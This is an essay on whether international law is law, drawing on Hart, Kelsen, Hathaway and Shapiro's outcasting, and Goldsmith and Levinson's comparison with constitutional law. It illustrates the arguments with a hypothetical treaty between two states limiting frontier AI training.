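Payandeh argues that states and courts treat this list as a statement of what counts as law, which is what a rule of recognition provides. Article 38 cannot give itself authority, and neither can Article 26 on keeping treaties, but Hart never required a rule of recognition to be written down. It exists because officials accept it. Some rules also rank above others, since peremptory norms override treaties and obligations under the UN Charter override those under other agreements. Lawyers may struggle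 to state the whole rule, but they have the same difficulty with domestic systems, and Hart never fully stated the rule for one.

Payandeh has a more damaging argument about rules that nobody practises. Without a rule of recognition, Hart has to say that an international rule exists only because states accept and use it. But the UN Charter empowers the Security Council to enforce the International Court's judgments, and lawyers regard that provision as valid law although the Council has hardly ever used the power. Likewise, a treaty between two states is law as soon as it enters into force, before either has practised it. Hart could answer that states do practise the general rule that treaties bind. But then, for treaties at least, lawyers can use that rule to tell in advance that a new one will be law, without waiting to see whether states accept and use it.

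It is harder to tell whether a customary rule is law. Lesser cites a 1998 British case about whether to extradite Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. Lord Slynn, one of the judges, reviewed conventions, UN resolutions and jurists' writings on international crimes and remarked that some of the statements "read as aspirations". A domestic judge may struggle to interpret a statute but seldom has to ask whether it is law. Lesser thinks this is probably still only a difference of degree.

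Green doubts that agreement among officials can support a rule of recognition. If the rule requires them to agree on nearly everything, persistent disputes about sources show that it does not exist, and if it requires only a little agreement, it cannot settle the disputes that matter. Some scholars, for example, treat a government's unilateral public commitment as a source of obligation, while others try to classify it as a treaty. That disagreement would matter if A's president announced a limit on training and B relied on it without signing anything. Green also objects that officials' treatment of something as a source does not explain why it ought to count as one.

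Critics have made similar objections to Hart's account of domestic law. If those objections succeed, they damage his theory of rules of recognition for domestic and international law alike, and give no reason to think that only international law lacks such a rule. A lawyer can also be certain that a ratified treaty is binding while unsure whether a presidential speech is.

### The missing judge

In *Is International Law a Hartian Legal System?*, Pavel (2018) agrees with Hart that international law is not a legal system, but for different reasons. She thinks that an international rule of recognition may already have been operating when he wrote, and that he made his test for a legal system look simpler than it is. According to Bisogni, she holds that international law fails the test because it lacks a rule of adjudication.

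This diagnosis fits the treaty rules better than Hart's own does. A and B know how to make a limit, and everyone can identify the text that contains it. But unless they give someone the authority, no one can rule on whether the text covers a military laboratory or whether A trained a model there. Payandeh points out that international courts and tribunals have multiplied and that their rulings are usually final. But the International Court still needs the consent of both states to hear a case, and a specialised tribunal can hear only the disputes assigned to it. Payandeh would reply that a legal order can have gaps in its courts' jurisdiction and still be a system, since constitutional law has such gaps too.

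Hart's history of early law makes the lack of a neutral body to rule on breaches look serious, because he thought it was worse to leave accusations unsettled than to leave punishment unorganised. If such a body found a state in breach, other states could join its accuser in responding without having to choose between the two governments' accounts.

### Kelsen and the law of self-help

For Kelsen, a legal order is an organised way of applying force, and a legal rule provides that if someone commits a certain wrong, a certain sanction ought to follow. He did not need Austin's sovereign, because the law itself could authorise someone to apply the sanction. His theory still required sanctions, so if there were none between states, he would have had to agree with the sceptics.

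Kelsen found international law's sanctions in reprisals and war. A reprisal is a normally illegal act, such as seizing another state's property, that a state commits in answer to a wrong. Kelsen thought that a state using reprisals or war to answer a wrong was carrying out the law on behalf of the whole community. He compared it to a society where custom entitles a murdered man's relatives to kill the murderer. The relatives are not policemen, but the law authorises their act, unlike the original murder.

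Kelsen called international law primitive, meaning that the injured party does what courts and police do in a more developed legal order. In a passage that Lefkowitz quotes, he wrote that in international law "the technique of self-help, characteristic of primitive law, prevails". Hart agreed that international law relies on self-help. Kelsen also considered collective punishment a primitive feature, because a war or a reprisal falls on a whole population, most of whom had no part in the wrong.

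War can be a sanction only if the law forbids other wars. If a state may attack whenever it likes, its attack is neither a wrong nor a response to one. Kelsen therefore adopted a version of the old doctrine of just war, which holds that every war either violates international law or responds to a violation. He conceded that legal science could not prove this reading over the rival one, that states are free to go to war, and he preferred it partly because it allowed international law to be law. A sceptic will object that he chose the premise to suit the conclusion. The UN Charter later made it much easier to argue that law restricts war, but it also took away most of an injured state's right to use force. If A exceeded a training limit, B could not now lawfully bomb A's data centre for that reason alone, and would have to rely on peaceful countermeasures.

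Self-help also leaves each side judging its own case. If B seizes A's assets, B will call the seizure a sanction, and A, insisting that it kept the limit, will call it theft and retaliate. Under Kelsen's theory, only one of them is right, but there is no third party to decide which.

Kelsen and Hart also disagreed about what unites a legal order. Kelsen traced the validity of every rule to a higher one. The pact between A and B is valid because custom makes treaties binding, and custom is valid because of a basic norm, which lawyers have to presuppose if they treat custom as creating law. Hart wanted a rule that people could observe officials following, and he objected to a presupposed norm in domestic law too. Haque thinks Hart's charge that the basic norm is a useless repetition misses the point, since saying that states *ought* to follow custom does not merely repeat the fact that they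 accept it. That is a fair defence of Kelsen, but B can learn little about whether the law between states is well organised from a basic norm that lawyers can always presuppose.

### What each would say about one treaty

Suppose A and B have ratified their limit on frontier AI and it has entered into force. Hart would say that A has a legal duty to comply, even if nobody can punish it, because states accept the rule that treaties bind. The lack of police would not make the pact a lesser kind of law in his view. He saw a difference in kind between a set of rules and a legal system, and he thought that international law, which he considered a set of rules, might one day become a system.

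Kelsen would say that A's secret training run is a wrong because international law authorises B to respond to it with a sanction. He thinks international law differs from domestic law in degree, depending on how far a community has handed judging and punishing to central bodies. Waldron and Payandeh also think Hart exaggerated the difference. Lefkowitz treats the division of labour as a matter of degree but thinks the gap is wide, because international law leaves far more of its rules open to dispute than a working domestic system does. Pavel would accept the pact as valid law but still say that the international order lacks a necessary part of a legal system.

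States A and B could agree in the treaty that a tribunal will decide any dispute about the limit. Kelsen would count the clause as a step towards centralised law, though B would still have to enforce the ruling. Hart would point out that the tribunal has authority over A and B only because they granted it, and that it has none over a third state with its own data centres.

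## Enforcement by exclusion instead of force

If a tribunal ruled that A had broken the limit on training, it wouldn't send anyone to A's data centre to carry out the ruling. B would have to act on it, perhaps by refusing to trade with A. A sceptic takes this as proof that the limit isn't law, because a legal system should enforce its own rules, by force if necessary. Hathaway and Shapiro accept for the sake of argument that law needs enforcement, but they deny that the enforcer has to belong to the legal system or that enforcement has to be violent.

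In Hathaway and Shapiro's parking example, an employer withholds a driver's unpaid fine from his wages. The employer is not an official and uses no force, though officials can step in if he refuses to withhold the money. Hathaway and Shapiro ask whether a legal system could rely on people like the employer without those officials. They call the non-violent part of this enforcement outcasting, which means denying a violator the benefits of cooperation or membership. They find examples in two medieval legal systems.

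### Iceland and the medieval Church

Settlers, mostly Norwegian, reached Iceland between about 870 and 930 and set up a society with no king. From 930 a national assembly, the Allthing, met every June. It had courts and a legislative council, and an official called the Lawspeaker recited a third of the laws from memory each year. But Iceland had no police, public prosecutors or prisons, and nobody whose job was to carry out a judgment.

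A victim had to bring the case himself. If he won a minor case, the court ordered the offender to pay a fine of three marks. An offender who didn't pay became a "lesser outlaw" and had to leave the country for three years. If he stayed, he became a full outlaw and lost the protection of the law for life. Anyone could kill him without penalty, and his prosecutor had a duty to do so. Anyone who sheltered him risked outlawry too. As with a parking ticket, ignoring one penalty led to a harsher one, but here private people carried out the later steps. The threat was serious because few Icelanders could survive for long without property or neighbours.

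Iceland is an answer to only half of the sceptic's case, since its outlaws still faced violence. The Catholic Church's canon law, from the twelfth century on, comes closer to answering the rest. The Church had trained judges and courts of appeal, with the pope's court at the top. Bishops could keep armed men and threaten to use them, but not actually use them against an offender who resisted. They could excommunicate him instead. Priests enforced minor excommunication by refusing him the sacraments. Under major excommunication, other Christians were forbidden to talk, eat or do business with him. Except in special cases such as heresy, a court first had to warn him and hear his defence, and he could appeal.

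The Church could still call on force by handing a stubborn offender to the secular authorities. In England, from the early thirteenth century, a bishop could wait forty days after an excommunication and then ask the royal chancery to have the offender imprisoned, which it routinely did. Louis IX of France refused such requests because he thought they would lead to grave injustice. Hathaway and Shapiro point out that the Church had this help only in some countries and only from the thirteenth century, so its law did not depend on it. Church courts also weakened excommunication by using it too freely. According to one French provincial assembly, most of the population was under sentence, which would have left too few people to make shunning effective.

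A sceptic might call these poor legal systems, which people abandoned once they could afford police. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that both societies wanted to do without official force. Icelanders valued having no king, and churchmen thought violence would taint their spiritual mission. Outside enforcement also continues today, since the United States government leaves much of the enforcement of its Clean Air Act to the states. It is harder to explain away the fact that Iceland and the Church both had courts that could judge a man without his agreement, whereas A and B have no such court unless they create one.

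### Five ways in which exclusion can vary

International organisations sometimes exclude states themselves. The World Health Organization, for example, can suspend the vote of a member that doesn't pay its dues. More often, organisations leave exclusion to other states. Hathaway and Shapiro sort these arrangements along five dimensions.

Exclusion may be permissive or mandatory. It was mandatory in 1992, when the Security Council ordered every UN member to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions on Libya to press it to cooperate with investigations into the bombing of two airliners. Exclusion is adjudicated if some authoritative body, which need not be a court, must first find that a violation occurred. It is in kind if the violator loses the same sort of benefit that it denied to others, as when postal services stop carrying the mail of a country that won't carry theirs. The rules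 may require the penalty to be proportional to the harm, and they may allow only the injured state to respond or let third parties join in.

These choices can combine in thirty-two ways, and Hathaway and Shapiro found real examples of eight. Three of their examples differ as follows.

| | Countermeasures | World Trade Organization | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive or mandatory | Permissive | Permissive | Mandatory |
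| Finding of a violation needed first | No | Yes | Yes |
| In kind | Usually | Yes | No |
| Proportional | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Who excludes the violator | The injured state | The injured state | All parties |

### What an injured state may do alone

States can take countermeasures without an institution. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure is an act that would normally violate a state's obligations to another state, but is lawful because it responds to a wrong by that state. Its purpose must be to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the harm. It must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", and it must end once the wrongdoer complies. The injured state may not take or continue countermeasures if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both sides. Hathaway and Shapiro class countermeasures as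 in kind, but the Commission's articles allow the injured state to suspend a different obligation from the one the wrongdoer broke.

France and the United States tested these rules in 1978. An American airline was flying passengers to London and moving them to a smaller plane for the flight on to Paris. France said the change of planes violated an air services agreement and, when one flight landed in Paris, sent it back to London without letting anyone off. The United States thought France was breaking the agreement, and ordered French airlines to file their flight schedules, which partly suspended their rights under it. Once the governments agreed to arbitration, the United States lifted the order and normal flights resumed. The arbitrators said a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence with the alleged breach". Each government believed it was responding to a violation by the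 other, but the dispute stayed small because both wanted the flights to continue and both accepted arbitration.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides a similar remedy, allowing a state to suspend or end a treaty after a material breach. This goes further than a countermeasure, which temporarily lifts only the injured state's obligations. If B suspends or ends its pact with A under Article 60, it also lifts A's obligations, leaving A legally free to continue the training programme that B had objected to.

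### The World Trade Organization without its appeal judges

A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that wants to retaliate must first bring a complaint. A panel hears both sides, and if the organisation finds a violation that the losing state won't correct, the winner may withdraw trade benefits up to an approved amount. Hathaway and Shapiro explain that trade in particular needs this step because industries that compete with imports favour tariffs, so a government may be looking for an excuse to impose them. A neutral finding shows that the violation was real. The delay also makes a cycle of retaliation less likely.

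The losing state can appeal before any retaliation begins, but in 2026 the WTO has no judges to hear the appeal because the United States has refused to let it fill the vacancies on its Appellate Body. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* called this a six-year blockade. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start choosing judges, and the United States again refused. The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that were not in the members' agreements, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

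The rest of the system still operates. At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to examine additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on its goods, and China and Türkiye asked for more time to settle a dispute over electric vehicles on which a panel had already reported. Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitration, but only for disputes among themselves. In other cases, a state that loses before a panel can appeal to a body that has no members, and the winner may never get permission to retaliate. Members have been discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would prevent losing states from blocking them with such appeals.

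In 2011 Hathaway and Shapiro could present the WTO as the leading example of exclusion controlled by a judge. It now fits that description only when the loser accepts the panel's report or has agreed to arbitration. States can still raise tariffs against one another, but often without the neutral finding that distinguishes a penalty from an ordinary trade war. The blockade also shows a weakness in relying on consent to appoint judges, since one powerful member has kept the seats empty against the wishes of 132 others.

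### Punishing a violator in another field

Other countries can easily take trade benefits away from one state, but they can't take away the protection of the ozone layer, which covers everyone, including people in a country that keeps making the chemicals that destroy it. The others could respond by making more of those chemicals themselves, but that would harm them too. Hathaway and Shapiro conclude that when an agreement produces a public benefit like this, the penalty has to fall in another field. They call such penalties cross-countermeasures.

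If a government bound by the European Convention on Human Rights tortures its citizens, other governments can hardly retaliate by torturing their own citizens. But the convention's members also belong to the Council of Europe, which gives them access to more than two hundred treaties and many joint programmes. In an extreme case, the Council can expel a member that refuses to obey the convention's court.

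If no suitable benefit exists, a treaty's drafters can create one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to limit, and eventually stop, the production of substances that damage the ozone layer. Parties may trade some of these substances with one another but not with countries outside the treaty. The ban gives outsiders a reason to join and members something to lose. When a party exceeds its limits, the others first try to bring it back into compliance through talks. If the talks fail, they can suspend its trading rights, and every other party must then stop trading those substances with it. Hathaway and Shapiro give no example of such a suspension, so their account doesn't show how well the penalty works in practice.

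They offer further rules for designing penalties. Cutting off a trading partner is expensive for the states that do it, so a treaty may need to make it compulsory. If the injured state is too small to matter to the violator, the treaty should require other states to join in. Sanctions by Britain, Chad and Niger alone would have put little pressure on Libya. Libya eventually surrendered two suspects for trial after the United Nations ordered all its members to impose sanctions.

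A limit on AI training creates much the same difficulty as a limit on ozone-depleting chemicals. If one state exceeded the limit, the other could retaliate in kind by exceeding it too, but that would restart the race the pact was meant to prevent. By Hathaway and Shapiro's reasoning, the two states should agree on a penalty in some other field, such as trade.

### What exclusion cannot do

Exclusion works only on a state that has something to lose. Hathaway and Shapiro's example is Burma under military rule, which by 2011 was already so isolated that other countries had few benefits left to withdraw. As with any method of enforcement, enforcers must also be able to detect violations. Rules against dumping oil at sea have long been hard to enforce because inspectors struggle to trace a slick to a ship, and B would similarly struggle to detect a hidden training run. Exclusion also has a risk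 of its own, because states withhold cooperation in order to restore it, and if they do this too often the whole arrangement may collapse.

Enforcement by exclusion also favours powerful states. Antigua won a WTO case against American restrictions on its online gambling companies, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year, a small fraction of what it had asked for. By 2011 Antigua had not used this right. It had more to lose from a quarrel than the United States did, since the United States supplied 58.2 percent of Antigua's imports in 2007. If many states need what A sells, they may likewise decide to overlook its training programme.

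Hathaway and Shapiro consider non-violence the most important limit of enforcement by exclusion, because a determined violator may ignore the exclusion. Under the main treaty on pollution from ships, a port must forbid a substandard tanker to sail until its owners repair it. If the captain sails anyway, only force will stop him. A boycott avoids this weakness because it doesn't need the target's obedience. B can stop selling chips to A whether or not A accepts the decision, but it cannot switch off A's data centre by declaring that A has lost the right to run it.

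### Whether exclusion leaves states free

Hathaway and Shapiro think their account should reassure people who fear for national sovereignty. They argue that if international law can only withdraw benefits it created, it cannot take away a state's independence, and a state that refuses to join is just a "voluntary outcast". Some of the scholars who discussed the article on Opinio Juris, an international law blog, in November 2011 were not reassured.

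Maduro, a scholar of European Union law, argues in Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* that exclusion hurts because states depend on one another. A state outside an agreement is still affected by what its neighbours do but has no say in the rules. He therefore thinks that outcasting, or enforcement by exclusion, shows how limited sovereignty has become. The Montreal Protocol supports his argument. Countries that never joined lost trade they had been free to carry on with its members before the treaty existed, so exclusion deprived them of more than the benefits the treaty had created.

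Maduro also asks readers to imagine a country that enforced its domestic law by outcasting. He expects nobody would want to live there, even if the method worked, because the law would not apply predictably or equally. He warns that the better outcasting works between states, the more it will strain the legitimacy of international law. Hathaway and Shapiro concede much of this when they discuss Antigua, but they add that states were unequal long before anyone practised outcasting and that shared rules can sometimes make the inequality less harmful.

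In *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (Opinio Juris), Peter Spiro doubts that the theory covers much beyond treaties between states. He says it fits poorly with soft law, meaning commitments without legal obligation, because there is often no formal membership to lose. It also fits poorly with the International Criminal Court, which sends individuals to prison. Even treaty organisations, he says, rarely expel members, and most of their penalties are informal. *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond Part II* (2011) agrees that the theory treats states as sovereign, but rejects the conclusions that opponents of international institutions draw from this.

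*The role of outcasting in the world order* (2018), a response to a later book by Hathaway and Shapiro, argues that outcasting is hardly new, since lawyers have long known it as reprisals or self-help and now call it countermeasures. It mainly recommends bringing such measures under international control. The empty bench at the WTO shows how hard that is when a leading state objects.

### What counts as enforcement

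Kleinfeld (2011), in *Enforcement and the Concept of Law*, agrees that outcasting can be legal enforcement but thinks Hathaway and Shapiro never say what enforcement is. In his example, a thief steals a painting from a museum, and a court that everybody ignores orders its return. If a car carrying the painting crashes and throws it back into the museum, nobody has enforced the order. The order also hasn't been enforced if an eloquent art lover persuades the thief to return the painting, because her power to persuade him didn't come from the law.

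Kleinfeld defines legal enforcement as using a power created by law to bring about what the law requires. A penalty counts only if a legal rule requires or permits others to impose it, as with Icelandic outlawry and WTO retaliation. Public scorn and electoral defeat do not count, although Hathaway and Shapiro had treated them as ways of enforcing the law against a president. Other governments would be enforcing the treaty against A if it required them to stop selling chips to A for cheating and they did so, but not if they merely came to dislike A.

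His test makes the idea of outcasting more precise, but it does not show that outcasting works. Kleinfeld says that the article identifies a mechanism but leaves open whether it gets results, which is what sceptics doubt most. *Gary Bass Responds to Hathaway and Shapiro on Outcasting* (2011) accepts that international law is law, but also asks for evidence of when outcasting changes what states do. *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond* (2011) describes their explanation of why different treaties use different penalties as a first step. That step is small because a penalty can suit its purpose on paper and still fail to deter anyone.

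Kleinfeld also disagrees with the sceptic about how much enforcement matters. Even under the strongest government, some people break the law and get away with it, and the law they broke is still law, so perfect enforcement can't be a requirement. But he thinks enforcement is part of what makes law what it is. He compares law to democracy, which is partly made up of values such as equality. A government can be more or less democratic, but if it falls too far short of those values, it stops being a democracy. Law, in his view, is made up of four values: effectiveness, legitimate authority, moral good sense and enough objectivity to distinguish it from politics. A legal system can be weak in one of them and still count as law, but it can't be very weak in too many.

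On this view, poor enforcement would make the pact between A and B less fully law but would not disqualify it, and the two states could partly make up for this with clear terms and a fair way of settling disputes. Kleinfeld points out that critics also doubt international law's authority, its moral judgment and its independence from politics, but he thinks it can be fully law in the right institutional setting.

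## The comparison with constitutional law

Exclusion may let B punish A, but there is still no authority above the two states that can make A obey. There is no authority above the US government either, yet few people conclude that the American Constitution is a lesser kind of law. Goldsmith and Levinson built their 2009 article on this comparison. They examined whether three standard complaints about international law, that it is uncertain, unenforced and at odds with sovereignty, also apply to American constitutional law.

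Ordinary domestic law works because the state's legislature, courts and police back it. A shopkeeper fined by a court is weaker than the state that enforces the fine. International and constitutional law both try to restrain the state itself, so neither can fully rely on the state's own institutions. Goldsmith and Levinson therefore group the two as public law, or law for states, and think the more useful distinction is between this group and ordinary domestic law.

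### Settling what the rules mean

Two international courts can disagree about the law with nobody to decide between them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for the acts of a rebel group abroad only if it has "effective control" of the group. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected that test and required only "overall control". Governments disagree in the same way. The United States and Britain thought their 2003 invasion of Iraq complied with the United Nations Charter, but most other countries disagreed.

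The American Constitution has a single text, a procedure for amending it and a Supreme Court to interpret it, so it looks much tidier than international law. Goldsmith and Levinson argue that the text settles little beyond the basic structure of government, such as the two chambers of Congress and the equal representation of states in the Senate. They quote the legal scholar David Strauss, who concludes that "the text matters most for the least important questions". Judges have read phrases like "equal protection" in very different ways over the years, and courts apply the First Amendment to the states even though it mentions only Congress.

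A legislature can rewrite a statute if it dislikes how courts read it. No continuously sitting legislature can do the same to the Constitution, and its drafters deliberately made amendment difficult. Many of the largest constitutional changes have therefore come without an amendment. The federal government grew enormously, presidents came to dominate foreign policy, and courts developed a law of equality between the sexes while a proposed amendment on the subject was failing. Formal amendments also did not always change much. For long periods officials disregarded the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying people the vote because of their race.

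Goldsmith and Levinson accept that the Supreme Court does more than anything else to make constitutional law look like law, and that without the Court, constitutional law would seem much closer to international law. But the Court decides only a small share of constitutional questions, though most people would say it settles them. Many never reach any court, and Congress, the president and the states answer them by political struggle. The Court also changes its mind, as when it appeared to abolish the death penalty in 1972 and conditionally allowed it again in 1976.

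Americans have not always accepted the Supreme Court as the final interpreter of the Constitution. The historian Larry Kramer argues that for most of the country's history, ultimate authority over the Constitution belonged to the people. On his account, a branch of government, a state or a social movement can propose a new reading, which succeeds if enough others adopt it. Goldsmith and Levinson remark that this would be an unsurprising description of international law.

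Goldsmith and Levinson think the problem comes from the purpose of constitutional courts. A group that loses a case about a statute can ask the legislature to change it, but one that loses a case about the Constitution can usually only try to change the court's mind, so it attacks the ruling, the method behind it or the judges. European constitutional courts have clearer authority, but they work with more detailed texts that are easier to amend, and politicians openly choose their judges for limited terms. Goldsmith and Levinson suspect that a court can gain the power to settle disputes only by staying closer to ordinary politics.

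They acknowledge an important limit to this part of the comparison. Ordinary domestic law depends on a settled core of constitutional law, but it does not depend on international law in the same way. Americans disagree about abortion and war powers, but not about whether the House of Representatives can pass a statute by itself or who won the presidency and can sign bills. If they did, nobody could tell which statutes were valid, and ordinary law would collapse too. International law also has a settled core, including the rules on what counts as a state or a treaty, but much outside that core is disputed.

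### Making the state obey

James Madison, one of the main designers of the Constitution, worried that written limits on government would be "parchment barriers". He had watched majorities repeatedly violate state bills of rights. Courts do not solve this problem, because they control neither soldiers nor money. A judge who rules against the president depends on other people to carry out the ruling, and many of them work for the president.

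Presidents have sometimes refused to obey or enforce court rulings, or threatened to refuse. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled against Georgia, which had imprisoned a missionary for living on Cherokee land without the state's permission. Georgia ignored the decision, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to support the Court. He allegedly joked that Chief Justice John Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it. In *Ex parte Merryman* (1861), early in the Civil War, Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that the president had no power to suspend a prisoner's right to challenge his detention. Abraham Lincoln ignored the ruling. In 1942, Franklin Roosevelt threatened not to respect an unfavourable decision in *Ex parte Quirin*, a case about German saboteurs facing a military trial. The justices knew of the threat when they deliberated, and they decided for the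 government.

Goldsmith and Levinson call these a small number of exceptions, and say that officials have generally complied with judgments in particular cases. Decisions meant to change how a whole society behaves have met more resistance. After the Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) that states could not segregate schools by race, white politicians across the South organised a campaign they called "massive resistance". Some public schools still held prayers decades after the Court prohibited them.

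*Brown* is a weaker parallel with international law than *Merryman*, because Arkansas, unlike Lincoln, had a stronger power above it. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock so that nine black students could attend a white high school. Goldsmith and Levinson see no great puzzle when a national majority imposes its will on one region, and compare this to powerful states coercing weaker ones. A's position resembles that of the national government, which nobody can send troops against.

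The Court has seldom tried to stop a united national majority. When it struck down parts of Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s, he threatened to add new justices, and the Court gave way. Realists say that treaties mostly require states to do what they would have done anyway, and Goldsmith and Levinson suspect the same of constitutions. Many constitutional rules, they write, "lock doors that powerful political actors do not much care about opening". A low rate of open violation is therefore weak evidence that either kind of law constrains those subject to it.

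This explanation does not fit some cases. States with large populations accept having only two senators each, and popular presidents leave office at the end of their second term, even though these rules deny them something they want.

Disputes during Donald Trump's second term have made the question of obedience urgent again. In March 2025 the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden it to send him there. In April the Supreme Court held that the government had to "facilitate" his release. Officials argued for weeks that the word required very little of them, without openly refusing to comply, and in June they brought him back to face criminal charges. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that judges had ruled against the administration in 165 lawsuits, and that officials were accused of defying or frustrating the courts in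 57 of them.

The newspaper counted accusations of delay and misleading answers as well as disobedience, so its figure of about a third is not a rate of violation. It also covers only the first six months of the term. But the Abrego Garcia case shows how uncertainty about a rule can make it harder to enforce. A government that does not want to be seen breaking the law can dispute what the order means, much as A says that the limit on training never covered military laboratories. Still, the court got part of what it ordered, even though it could not force the government to comply.

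### How a constitution enforces itself

If nobody outside the government can make it obey the constitution, the pressure has to come from people inside the political system. Madison proposed dividing power among officials who would each want to protect their own share. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He expected Congress to resist a president who took over its powers, and the states to resist a national government that took over theirs. Goldsmith and Levinson note that not all of these rivalries have worked as he hoped.

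The losers of one contest may also obey because they expect to compete again. A party in power can leave its opponents free to criticise it on the understanding that they will do the same when they win. It may also support independent courts because they could protect it once its rivals control the rest of the government. Scholars of international relations use the same logic of repeated cooperation to explain why states keep treaties. The logic holds only if both sides think power might later change hands.

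A third explanation, from the political scientist Barry Weingast, is coordination among citizens. Suppose a government wants to take away one group's rights. If the other groups do nothing, it will probably succeed. But if each group will resist a violation of anyone's rights, the government faces all of them at once and has good reason to hold back. To act together, the groups need to recognise the same act as a violation, and a written rule or a court's ruling can help by giving them all the same signal. A court with no force of its own therefore still matters, because it helps people who do have power to act together.

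People may also keep to a constitution they dislike because a replacement would be hard to negotiate and might be worse. The American text makes this easier by being specific where having some rule matters more than which rule it is, and vague where a specific rule might have prevented agreement. A constitution also gives officials powers they would not otherwise have, so a president who broke every limit on the office would undermine the rules that make other people follow his orders.

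These explanations all treat people's interests as fixed, but law may change what people want. Madison thought that a bill of rights might gradually become part of "the national sentiment", even if nobody enforced it. Some scholars believe that *Brown* taught white Americans that segregation was wrong, though others doubt that the Court had much influence of this kind. Psychological research gives some support to the idea that people accept decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair.

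Goldsmith and Levinson argue that these mechanisms have close counterparts in relations between states, and note that theories of the separation of powers arose at about the same time as theories of the balance of power. They list possible mechanisms but don't measure how well any of them works. Some would work badly for the pact between A and B. Citizens can't coordinate against a violation they never hear about, such as a secret training run. A party that loses an election can also expect to compete in the next one, but a state that falls far behind because its rival cheated may not expect another chance.

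### Why other people's consent should bind

Even if a rule works, the people living under it may ask what justifies restricting them. International lawyers usually answer that their state consented. Goldsmith and Levinson think this answer often stretches the meaning of consent. After decolonisation, new states objected to customary rules against seizing foreign-owned property, and Western governments told them they had inherited the rules along with statehood. Victors in war have imposed peace treaties on defeated countries. Some modern treaties create organisations that can later change the rules, sometimes over a member's objection.

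The US Constitution's origin in "the people" gives it less of an advantage over international law than Americans tend to assume. Most states excluded women, black people and poor white men from voting on the Constitution, many eligible voters stayed at home, and historians are unsure whether a majority of the population supported it. After the Civil War, the defeated Southern states ratified new amendments under pressure from the victors, which Goldsmith and Levinson see as little different from a peace treaty.

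Time makes the problem worse. Thomas Jefferson objected to perpetual constitutions because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Strauss updated Jefferson's point by noting that Americans would find it bizarre if the Canadian parliament tried to govern them on race discrimination or religious freedom, though he thinks they have far more in common with the Canadians of the 1990s than with the Americans of the 1780s.

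Some defenders of constitutions reply that a people may want to tie its own hands, as someone does by signing a contract. In peacetime it can commit itself to protecting civil liberties because it knows that it may panic in a war. Critics answer that people may simply want different things in war and in peace, and ask why the earlier preference should win. Another reply comes from the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who argues that certain periods of intense public debate, such as the New Deal, express the people's will better than everyday politics does. But some mass movements, such as the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s, are not admirable.

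Others redefine sovereignty or democracy. On this view, a law that protects minorities' right to vote does not restrict democracy, because democracy includes that right. Some international lawyers similarly say that sovereignty includes a duty to protect one's own population, so a state that commits atrocities cannot invoke its sovereignty in its defense. Goldsmith and Levinson object that if the definition includes enough rights, little remains of the idea that people govern themselves by making decisions.

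Jed Rubenfeld, another constitutional scholar, thinks the two kinds of law differ fundamentally here because Americans gave themselves the Constitution, while foreigners help write international law. Goldsmith and Levinson accept that if only Americans may make law for Americans, international law fails that test. But they deny that arguments from consent support constitutions any better than treaties. They also accept that one system may follow the wishes of living majorities more closely than another, but say that showing this requires evidence about particular institutions.

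I think their case is strongest on this point, and they could have taken it further. A treaty often lets a state leave after giving notice, while an American who rejects part of the Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states to change it by formal amendment. If present consent is what matters, a treaty with an exit clause may have a stronger claim to authority than the Constitution does, at least over the governments that joined it.

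### What they do not claim

Goldsmith and Levinson say they are offering "a new conceptual tool" and make no claim about the philosophical nature of law. They also take no position on how much constitutional or international law changes what governments do, or on which changes it more. International law may turn out to have a much worse record. The world has more people than any one country, and their interests and values vary more, so states find it harder to build common institutions, agree on what counts as a violation and respond together. Goldsmith and Levinson expect law for states to work better on subjects where the parties' interests overlap, such as trade, than on subjects that divide them, such as global warming.

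In their conclusion, they qualify even the distinction between law for states and ordinary law. They describe a state as what exists when people have largely solved the problems of agreeing on rules, enforcing them and accepting the result. Because these problems can be partly solved, statehood is a matter of degree. The European Union, for example, has built courts and lawmaking bodies that make its treaties increasingly resemble a constitution. If international institutions solved the problems completely, the result would be the domestic law of a new and larger state.

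A's police station has no equivalent above A and B. That separates their pact from A's parking rules, and someone can call it a difference in kind, but it separates A's constitution from those rules too. The differences that Goldsmith and Levinson find between the pact and the constitution are mostly ones of degree, except that ordinary law depends on a settled constitutional core.

### Whether constitutional rules are legal rules

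Austin would have accepted the comparison and concluded that neither treaties nor constitutions are law. Most lawyers think Hart showed why Austin was wrong. In *Are Constitutional Norms Legal Norms?*, Waldron (2006) doubts that Hart's theory answers that question so easily.

A judge can use Hart's rule of recognition to determine that a tax statute is law and a rule of etiquette isn't. But many constitutional rules are themselves part of the rule of recognition or of the rules for changing the law, and there is no further rule for determining which of them are legal. Waldron compares them to the rules that set up the International Rugby Board, which can change the rules of rugby even though the rules establishing it are not rules of rugby.

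His main example is royal assent. A bill in the British Parliament becomes law only if the monarch assents to it, and a second rule requires the monarch to assent to every bill that has properly passed. No British monarch has refused since Queen Anne rejected a bill on the Scottish militia in 1708. Everyone in British politics regards the second rule as binding, and without it an unelected monarch could veto the decisions of an elected house. Hart nevertheless wrote that the monarch has no legal duty to assent. Like most British lawyers, he called the rule a convention because courts do not enforce it.

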